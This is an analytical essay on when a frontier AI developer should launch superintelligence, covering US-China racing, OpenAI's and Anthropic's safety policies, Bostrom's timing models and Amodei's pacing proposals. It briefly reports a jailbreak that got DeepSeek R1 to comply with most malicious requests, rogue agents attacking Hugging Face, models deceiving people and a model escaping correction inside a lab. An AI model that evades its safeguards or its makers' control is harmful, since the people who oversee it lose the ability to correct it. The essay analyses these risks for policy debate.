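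The case for a high r is that Chinese labs have weaker safety practices. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreaking technique to get round the refusals of DeepSeek's R1-0528 model, it complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Chinese labs also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

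These figures are good evidence that people could misuse Chinese models, but much weaker evidence that a Chinese superintelligence would be more likely to escape its makers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were American, and Martin describes that incident as OpenAI effectively losing control of its technology.

Anthropic wants the United States to tighten controls on chip exports, stop Chinese labs from copying American models by training on their outputs, and promote American AI abroad, but it doesn't conclude that American companies should launch early. It thinks the chip controls and the limits on copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its favourable scenario, American labs release new models in 2028 and Chinese labs have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules. In the other scenario, Chinese labs are only a few months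 behind, and China gains ground by putting AI to use faster. Anthropic fears that companies in such a close race would release models without prudent safety measures and that governments would hesitate to regulate them. It therefore mainly recommends lowering q, which would make delay safer.

Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, which weakens the claim about decisive power. If the contest stays open, a country that falls behind for a few months may be able to regain the lead, but nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe. Yet Anthropic expects leading models to help build their successors, so that an advantage in computing power compounds into a durable lead. The argument for haste is much stronger if the lead soon becomes permanent than if rivals can keep overtaking each other.

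American officials make the argument more bluntly. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, relays Reuters reports of two such statements. On 15 September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said labs should be accountable for what they create, but the country had to stay ahead of China.

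Both men were speaking just after Amodei had called for slower development. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed think both American camps want to contain China and preserve US technological dominance. Qi adds that Amodei's essay also calls for tighter chip controls. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Anthropic's six-week delay that November is some evidence against his prediction, though the delay was short.

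The criticism has some force against Anthropic's position, because a company that asks for a slowdown and for controls that hold back its foreign rivals would benefit from both. But it is possible to pursue both containing China and reducing the danger from AI, and Anthropic openly does. The Chinese experts' charge also does not settle whether r or e is high for a Chinese launch.

### How the argument entered company policy

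OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to such harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards while still developing it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced an exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says that it would first meet these conditions:

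- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed
- say publicly that it is changing its requirements
- judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm
- still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective"

OpenAI doesn't complete the comparison in the last condition, but it presumably means more protective than the other developer's. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, sums up the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." Her summary leaves out the conditions. These are fairly demanding as written, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. An internal safety group advises, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

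The exception applies only after a rival has released a system, so OpenAI can't use it to lower its requirements just because it expects a rival to launch soon. The reasoning appears to be about marginal risk, a term OpenAI uses as a heading in the framework. If criminals can already get help from another company's unguarded model, weaker safeguards on OpenAI's model may add little harm. This makes sense for misuse but not for loss of control, because a second system that might escape adds to the chance of catastrophe even if a rival has already released a dangerous one.

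Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism when it appeared. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader criticism stated in its title. If that is right, the exception weakens rules that already constrained OpenAI only loosely.

The stronger rule in Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required a temporary pause in training if Anthropic's scaling outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. However, Anthropic had kept the right to revise the pledge if other developers were not making similar commitments.

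Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, but it has also committed to staying in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

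Anthropic's stated reason was almost exactly the argument from rivals. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones could no longer do safety research, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

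Anthropic's announcement (2026) also gives reasons besides rivals for replacing its old policy. In some cases the company had been unable to tell for certain whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and the political climate had turned against regulation. It also feared that one company might be unable to achieve some of the old policy's protections alone. Its example is a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers currently out of reach. A company bound by such a standard could have had to pause indefinitely while its rivals carried on.

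The new policy's largest gap is where the stakes are highest. One of its thresholds covers AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. For such systems, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic itself plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, keep and analyse records of its AI development, and publish reports for outside review. But it says it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. It has therefore promised to look for misalignment and report on it, but has not promised to stop if the case for safety turns out weak.

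In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require it. But employees, governments and rivals can no longer point to a rule that requires the company to pause.

### When rivals reason the same way

Anyone in the race can make this argument. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* points out that an autocracy would find a democratic victory as repulsive as a democracy would find an autocratic one. Zhou Mi, another expert in the Global Times article, thinks Americans assume that other countries would do to them what Americans would do to others.

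The symmetry is a bigger problem for claims about carelessness than for claims about hostility. If two developers each believe that the other's launch would be more likely to cause a catastrophe, at least one of them is wrong. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky warns that a developer can easily talk itself into believing that its systems are safer than everyone else's and that it should therefore go ahead. But each side can be right, by its own values, that the other's victory would be terrible, because e depends on whose values one uses to judge the outcome.

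If both sides act on this, both may launch sooner than either wanted. According to the forum post, a country might also attack a rival's data centres to prevent a launch, even if it expected the system to be aligned. An early launch could therefore provoke a war, a risk that the break-even formula does not include.

A person who favours moving first can accept most of this, because an argument can be true even if an opponent can use it too. A rival that reasons the same way is also less likely to wait, which raises q and makes delay more dangerous. A commenter on the forum post replies more hopefully that if one company builds AI that serves only itself, another can sell AI that serves its customers, and people will buy that. On this view, making sure someone builds a good system is more reliable than trying to stop everyone from building a bad one. The commenter admits that this probably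 depends on how an intelligence explosion would unfold. Customers need time to choose the better product, and they may not have it if the first system quickly becomes far more powerful than any other.

### Unsafe systems and worse rivals

Even a very bad rival doesn't justify launching just any system. If the rival's launch would carry a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, the condition given earlier sets a minimum for how bad the rival's success must be before launching now could be better, even if the rival is certain to overtake.

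| Chance of catastrophe if the company launches now (p0) | Enmity (e) must be above |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | no minimum |
| 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 |

A company with a fairly safe system can justify launching early even if its rival isn't hostile, because the rival's greater carelessness is reason enough. If the company's system will probably fail, it can justify launching only if it believes the rival's success would be nearly as bad as extinction. If the rival might not overtake the company, that success would have to be even worse. So the company can't settle the matter by pointing to a dangerous rival unless it also has a reasonable estimate of p0, the number it is least able to measure.

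Many people who worry about rivals would accept this. Anthropic's paper and Johnson both argue for staying ahead and against a moratorium, but neither defends launching a system that its makers expect to fail. The risk is that a company under pressure will treat an argument for staying ahead as evidence that its system is safe enough.

### Who profits

The companies that make this argument earn money by continuing. Martin notes that in September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman had said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. AI stocks fell after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown, so even leaders who sincerely want to go slower have a strong financial reason not to.

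Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, disagrees. In his 2025 interview with Wiblin, he strongly rejects the idea that everyone in AI wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. If Martin is right, an enforceable agreement could release companies from a race they don't want. But if Karnofsky is right, some of them would race anyway, and their claim that rivals leave them no choice is partly an excuse. That would make q higher, but it would also be a reason to distrust the companies' estimates of it.

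A financial motive doesn't make the argument wrong, and the companies can point to times when they acted against their interests. Rodriguez calls it admirable that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security around Astra, a model that had proved extremely good at hacking. But she adds that outside testers then told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. She concludes that somebody has to set rules for all the companies at once. In its policy, Anthropic also favours having third parties judge the safety arguments of every frontier developer, including its own, but it isn't willing to wait for such a system before continuing.

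## The case for developing quickly and pausing before launch

Waiting would do harm even if the developer had no rivals. People die every day of diseases that a superintelligence might cure, and it might also help prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers. How much this matters depends mainly on whether one counts the interests of people who don't exist yet.

### When future people count

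Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* by making the loss from delay look as large as possible. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around an average star. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars, so it could hold 10^23 people at a time. For every second that humanity delays settling it, more than 10^13 potential lives are lost. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

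Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Such a delay would barely reduce the future's potential value, whereas extinction would eliminate it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1 per cent of the future is 10 million years if it lasts a billion.

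The argument assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life in the far future counts as much as one today, though Bostrom thought it would still hold if both assumptions were somewhat relaxed. Anyone who accepts the argument should accept a very long delay for a very small gain in safety.

In the same paper, Bostrom considered people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. In their view, the harm of extinction would be the loss of about 40 years of life for each living person, which is terrible but on a similar scale to world poverty and disease. They would also have a reason for haste if some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology. Bostrom concluded that they would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. He published a detailed attempt at that calculation in 2026.

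### Extinction from other causes

Waiting has a cost even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, because something else could wipe humanity out first. A short model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom cites, weighs this background risk against the risk of the launch. Suppose humanity faces a constant extinction rate δ per year, an aligned superintelligence would end that danger, and a misaligned one would kill everyone. Let p(t) be the chance that a launch at time t goes wrong. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until t multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds:

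e^(−δt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting helps as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing at a proportional rate above δ. The best time to launch is when that rate equals δ.

If safety work lowers the launch risk at a steady proportional rate k, that moment comes when the risk has fallen to

p* = δ / (δ + k)

For example, let the background risk be 0.1 per cent a year, and let safety work remove a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year (k ≈ 0.105). The launch should then wait until its risk falls to about 0.9 per cent. A system that starts at 50 per cent would take about 38 years to reach that level. A government that sees a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and cares mostly about that, would launch when the risk is still nearly 9 per cent.

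### Counting only people now alive

In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, here meaning that only the interests of existing people count. He also sets aside questions he calls arcane, such as the moral status of digital minds. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will probably die within decades, so he prefers to compare developing it to surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the popular comparison.

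His simplest model offers a choice between launching at once and never launching. It has four symbols:

- m0, the yearly death rate before superintelligence
- m1, the yearly death rate after a successful launch
- q0, the quality of a year of life before superintelligence
- q1, the quality of a year of life after a successful launch

The q's here are weights for quality of life and have nothing to do with q, the overtaking probability.

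At a constant death rate m, a person can expect to live another 1/m years. Never launching is therefore worth q0/m0, and launching with a risk x of killing everyone is worth (1 − x)q1/m1. Launching gives existing people more good years if

x < 1 − q0 m1 / (q1 m0)

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. He assumes that with superintelligence, people's death rate would stay at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If life is no better than before, the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent, and if it is twice as good, 98.6 per cent. But if a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

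Bostrom says that launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk stayed below 97 per cent, but he doesn't say that a risk that high is acceptable. Life expectancy is an average, and a commenter on his forum post suggests that perhaps only billionaires would get the longer lives. If a tenth of people got 1,400 years and the rest still got 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold 77 per cent, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

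### How long to wait

In the next model, the launch can happen at any time, and safety work removes the same proportion of the risk each year. With equal quality of life before and after, a person's expected remaining years if the launch happens at time t are

(1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t)(1 − p(t))/m1

The left-hand term counts the years lived before the launch. The other multiplies the chance of still being alive by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the years that would follow. This total is highest when the risk has fallen to

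p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

This is nearly the same formula as Binder's, but it uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year instead of an extinction risk of perhaps 0.1 per cent. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the launch should come when the remaining risk is about 19 per cent, rather than 0.9 per cent. The table gives this threshold for several rates of progress, along with the waits Bostrom reports.

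| Fall in risk per year | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

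Very slow and very fast progress on safety both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 0.1 per cent a year, waiting ten years lowers a 50 per cent risk by half a percentage point, while about a fifth of the people now alive die. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, it drops from 50 to 1 per cent in under two years, and further waiting gains little. The longest waits are justified between these extremes, when progress takes years but still lowers the risk enough to outweigh the deaths during the wait.

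In the model, the acceptable delay also depends heavily on whether future people count. Suppose a launch today would carry a 30 per cent risk. For people now alive, cutting that to 29 per cent is worth a delay of about seven months. If future people count too, the same reduction is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, by Bostrom's 2003 estimate.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

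The 97 per cent figure is based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years, so Bostrom also tries discounting them by 3 per cent a year. The 1,400 years then shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years to about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97 to 44 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

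If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold goes back up to 72 per cent. With a large enough improvement, discounting starts to favour haste, since impatient people want the better years soon. Yet even an enormous improvement doesn't make an immediate launch best in every case, because people must survive the launch as well as the wait to enjoy the better life. If a system's risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a wait of about three and a half years would be justified at this discount rate even if life after the launch were infinitely better.

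Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He uses a standard utility function in which each extra year adds slightly less than the one before, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics research. With discounting and doubled quality of life also included, a system whose risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year should wait 1.1 years before launch, whereas without risk aversion it should launch at once. Risk at launch remains high, at between 18 and 22 per cent for systems that start anywhere between 20 and 99 per cent and improve at that rate.

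Bostrom concludes that these adjustments leave the basic pattern of modest delays in place. That is true when safety improves by half or more each year, because the adjustments then change the waits by only months. When progress is slow, they can turn an immediate launch into a wait of decades or centuries, and when there is no progress, they can rule out launching at all.

### After the system exists

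Bostrom doubts that safety will improve at a steady rate. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until developers build the system. They can then examine the system itself, run it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects this to produce a "safety windfall", a period of rapid progress that slows as researchers solve the easier problems. He assumes the rates of progress, so they don't show how much safety a delay would add.

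In one of his scenarios, the system already exists and its risk falls at these rates:

- 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years
- 25 per cent a year for the next year
- 5 per cent a year for the next five years
- 2 per cent a year after that

He keeps the discounting, the doubled quality of life and the caution. Under these assumptions, a system with a 1 per cent risk should launch at once, and one with a 5 per cent risk should wait 3.6 months. The best pause is 1.3 years for a risk of 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80 per cent or more.

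Each of these pauses ends exactly when progress enters a slower phase. The recommended length therefore depends largely on how long Bostrom assumes each phase will last, and a longer burst of progress would have produced a longer pause. The risk also falls by only about half in the first 1.3 years, so a system that started with a 50 per cent risk would still have a 26 per cent risk at launch.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker also choose how fast to develop the system. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that development should be fast, with a pause before launch. If the system would normally be ten years away, and the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year until then, the best plan is to build it now and launch it 1.3 years later. In some scenarios with a very high initial risk, the launch should come later than it would by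 default, but faster development still helps because it brings the windfall forward.

The case for speed depends on the windfall removing the same share of the risk regardless of prior preparation. Skipping ten years of research would then lose only the 5 per cent a year that the research would have contributed. If researchers need those years to develop the theory and tools for studying the finished system, rushing would make the windfall smaller. The developer must also actually pause, which may be hard after winning a race to build the system.

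The death rate might also change around this time. Systems just short of superintelligence could spread new bioweapons or help start a war, while new medicines would need clinical trials before they saved many lives. Bostrom therefore thinks a sudden change is more likely to be for the worse. If the death rate doubled in the scenario above, the best pause would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months for a system at 20 per cent risk, and from 6.3 to 2.6 years for one at 80 per cent.

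### From a launch date to a launch policy

A developer won't know the risk exactly, so Bostrom's final model adds the rough safety tests described earlier. A new test takes place each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The developer then needs a policy for deciding, based on the results so far, whether to launch or keep working.

In the scenario where the system already exists, a developer that knew the risk was 1 per cent would launch immediately. A developer that is uncertain about the risk waits an average of 1.4 years when the true risk is 1 per cent and 8.9 years when it is 99 per cent.

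Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed pause for a developer that is equally unsure but runs no tests. In the same scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In a variant where safety improves twice as fast during the five-year phase, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. By his measure, testing leaves people better off in both cases, because in the variant the benefit of launching sooner outweighs the slightly higher risk.

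Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. OpenAI released Astra despite inconclusive outside tests, which is a reason not to assume that the people in charge will do so.

### Who gains from haste

Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. A dying person, for example, can't wait ten years for a safer launch the way a healthy 20-year-old can. On prioritarian views, which give extra weight to those who are worse off, the best launch date is therefore earlier.

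Bostrom rejects one argument for a later launch, which holds that about seventy years make a full life and later years add little. On that view, old people gain little from a successful launch, while young people could lose most of their lives in a failed one. He thinks late years seem less valuable mainly because they so often bring illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence might remove. He also notes that old people tend to value their time highly even under present conditions. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

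### How a pause can go wrong

In the models, a decision-maker simply chooses the launch date. In practice, someone would have to bring about a pause, and Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If people ignore warnings and no disaster follows, they may dismiss later ones too. Regulators might also write rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger.

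A pause could also move the work to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative states or secret projects. An exemption for national security could push it into the military. Governments that hear how powerful the technology is may compete harder for it. Countries that sign a treaty may cheat or accuse one another of cheating.

A pause could also do harm if it held. Enforcing it might require a control system that moves the world toward totalitarianism. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so AI would advance explosively when the pause ended. A recession could make people more hostile to one another, and everyone would be exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced. Activists might turn violent, while AI companies might unite in self-defense and sideline safety researchers. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

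A commenter on the forum post objects that many of the items on Bostrom's list describe failed pauses and so don't count against a successful one. This is fair for cheating and secret projects, but someone deciding whether to support a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail. The objection also doesn't answer the worries about enforcement or permanence, which apply to pauses that hold. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so he shows what could go wrong but not that a pause would do more harm than good. He also grants that an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might help, for instance by bringing in more money for safety work.

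He thinks a pause is least likely to backfire when the front-runner uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

### Objections to leaving out future people

In the discussion below his forum post, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve a vote in a "moral parliament" where several ethical views have some influence. His critics answer that assuming the person-affecting stance more or less determines his conclusion.

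One of them, Jan Kulveit, says that existing people want things that a count of life-years leaves out. They want their children to be happy, they want the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for one's children favours a later launch, but concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He says the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he has set aside. This concedes a lot, because the people who have that wish are alive now, so counting only existing people is no reason to ignore it.

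Another commenter objects that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answers that governments do far more for their current citizens than for future generations. The commenter accepts this but says caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

Another commenter rebuilt the basic timing model to include a little concern for future people, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. For a system with a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, this moves the launch from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 to about 6 per cent. Every launch in the basic model comes at least four years later. The case for launching within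 months therefore depends on people giving future generations almost no weight.

The same commenter notes that, under the simple model, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could have descendants, so anyone who cares about the future should consider the gamble even worse. Bostrom answers that the model describes only life expectancy, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead.

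### Postponing forever

The same critic suspects the launch would never come. If the model yields a three-year delay today, it might yield another three years next year, because the calculation would then include whoever was alive.

This doesn't happen in the basic model if safety keeps improving, because the recommended wait depends on how much risk remains. If a system's risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the recommended wait is 9.4 years. A year later the risk is 45 per cent and the recommended wait is 8.4 years, even if newborns have replaced everyone who died.

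The pause could go on indefinitely if real decision-makers are less consistent than those in Bostrom's model. He compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. People often give far more weight to immediate dangers than to distant ones, so they may postpone the launch each time the date arrives. Alternatively, each successive group of decision-makers might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades. Bostrom expects competition to prevent indefinite delay in most cases, but he worries about it more if one dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

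### Longer lives without superintelligence

Another commenter complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life substantially in the next few decades without superintelligence. Others mention cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. If people alive today have another way to live very long lives, they have less reason to accept a dangerous launch.

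Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would justify a longer wait. But he says longevity medicine has advanced slowly and very few people sign up for cryonics, even though he thinks there is a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which he takes as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible.

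His paper includes a case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system exists. In the scenario with the four rates above, the best delay before launching a system at 80 per cent risk is then 18 years instead of 6.3, or about 34 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. Even before treatments arrived, people could reasonably wait longer if they became confident that treatments were coming.

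The critic is still partly right, because Bostrom shows what a medical breakthrough would change but doesn't say how much weight to give it. Even a modest improvement, such as doubling remaining life expectancy to 80 years, would lower the launch threshold in the basic model from 19 to 10 per cent when risk falls by a tenth each year. The wait for a system that starts at 50 per cent risk would grow from 9.4 to about 15 years.

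### Ordinary deaths and short delays

Bostrom's models contain no rival, so they can't be used to decide whether a company in a race should launch early, but his death rates can be used to work out how much ordinary deaths should count in that decision. In the earlier example, a delay cuts the risk from 30 to 10 per cent. Assuming no rival can overtake, and without discounting, people now alive gain from that delay if it lasts less than about ten years. If the delay cuts the risk only to 25 per cent, the limit is about three years.

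A six-month delay would have to lower a 30 per cent risk by only about one percentage point to justify the ordinary deaths that would occur during it. For someone who counts only existing people, those deaths are therefore a strong reason against pausing for decades but a weak reason against pausing for a few months. For a company whose short lead allows a pause of only a few months, the chance of being overtaken would usually matter much more.

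## The case for slowing within the lead or by agreement

A company with a short lead has two options besides launching at once or letting a rival launch first. It can delay for less time than its lead and launch while it is probably still ahead, or it can try to get its rivals to slow down too, so that everyone has longer to work on safety. Amodei relies mainly on the lead that American companies already have. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants a slowdown agreed with China.

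The invented numbers from the earlier example illustrate the difference between the two options. Launching now, at a 30 per cent risk, is worth 0.70. A rival's launch carries a 40 per cent risk, and the rival's success would be half as bad as a catastrophe. If the company uses a six-month lead for safety work, its risk might fall to 25 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of being overtaken, which makes the delay worth 0.73. An agreement that gave everyone ten years might reduce the risk to 2 per cent. Even with a 10 per cent chance that a rival cheats and launches first, the agreement would be worth 0.91. It would remain better than the six-month delay unless that chance rose above about 37 per cent.

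The agreement looks better here on the assumptions that countries could reach it and that ten years would make launch much safer than six months would. If six months could reduce the risk to 5 per cent, countries would have little reason to negotiate.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei thinks extra time would be valuable now because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He doesn't think this was true in 2023. When people proposed a pause then, he recalls in his September essay, the question was what anyone would do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

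Amodei also thinks time is short. AI has begun to speed up AI development, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimates the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei proposes pacing, meaning that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, while outsiders check that they have. He opposes a full stop because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI could do great good, and because he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first two reasons depend on the third, because if nobody could build superintelligence safely, its benefits would never arrive and it would matter much less which country built it.

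A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends Anthropic's position as a bet. If the chance of things going right is about 80 per cent when Anthropic moves quickly and only 60 per cent when anyone else does, then stopping alone is a mistake. That follows if a rival is sure to take Anthropic's place, but the same numbers can still justify a delay. If a rival's success would be no worse than Anthropic's own, a delay that halved Anthropic's risk would be worthwhile as long as the chance of being overtaken stayed below one in three.

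Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them. He denies that the strategy is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic's recruits often say they chose the company because of a safety practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

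Mowshowitz thinks this concession weakens the case for staying in front. Anthropic's example may lead others to copy its safety practices, but its progress also leads them to race faster toward superintelligence. If even the best current practices are inadequate, as he believes, copying them doesn't make up for the faster race. Amodei also admits that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case further.

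### Five principles for a law

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and companies would agree on common standards and limits, and democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. In the November essay he proposed a law for companies at the frontier, built on five principles that Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) describes in some detail:

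- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, much as some banks have supervisors working inside them.
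- A much more capable new model would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before a company could use it to improve later frontier models.
- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The law would cover internal use, so it would address the danger described earlier, that a model might escape correction inside a laboratory before any product release. It would also impose legal duties on companies instead of relying on trust. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that backs out could endanger the public.

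The waiting period is Amodei's most specific proposal for slowing AI down. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. During the wait, people could study the new model before it helped design the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Safety work would be exempt. Without a wait, a hidden flaw in one model might affect several successors before anybody found it.

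Amodei would combine this law with export controls like those Anthropic recommended in *2028*. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cut off China's remote access to data centres, so that companies can develop their models more carefully.

### What Anthropic is doing without a law

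Anthropic is trying a weaker version of the wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model to research how to make later models more capable. Amodei admits that this is much shorter than the wait he wants Congress to require. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic can use the model for security and safety work during those two weeks if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

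Anthropic has separately postponed a training run from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems and now runs its most sensitive models on computing clusters that few people can access.

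In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, estimates how much these measures would slow AI. His figures come from the group's model of AI progress and are medians of wide distributions.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
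| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

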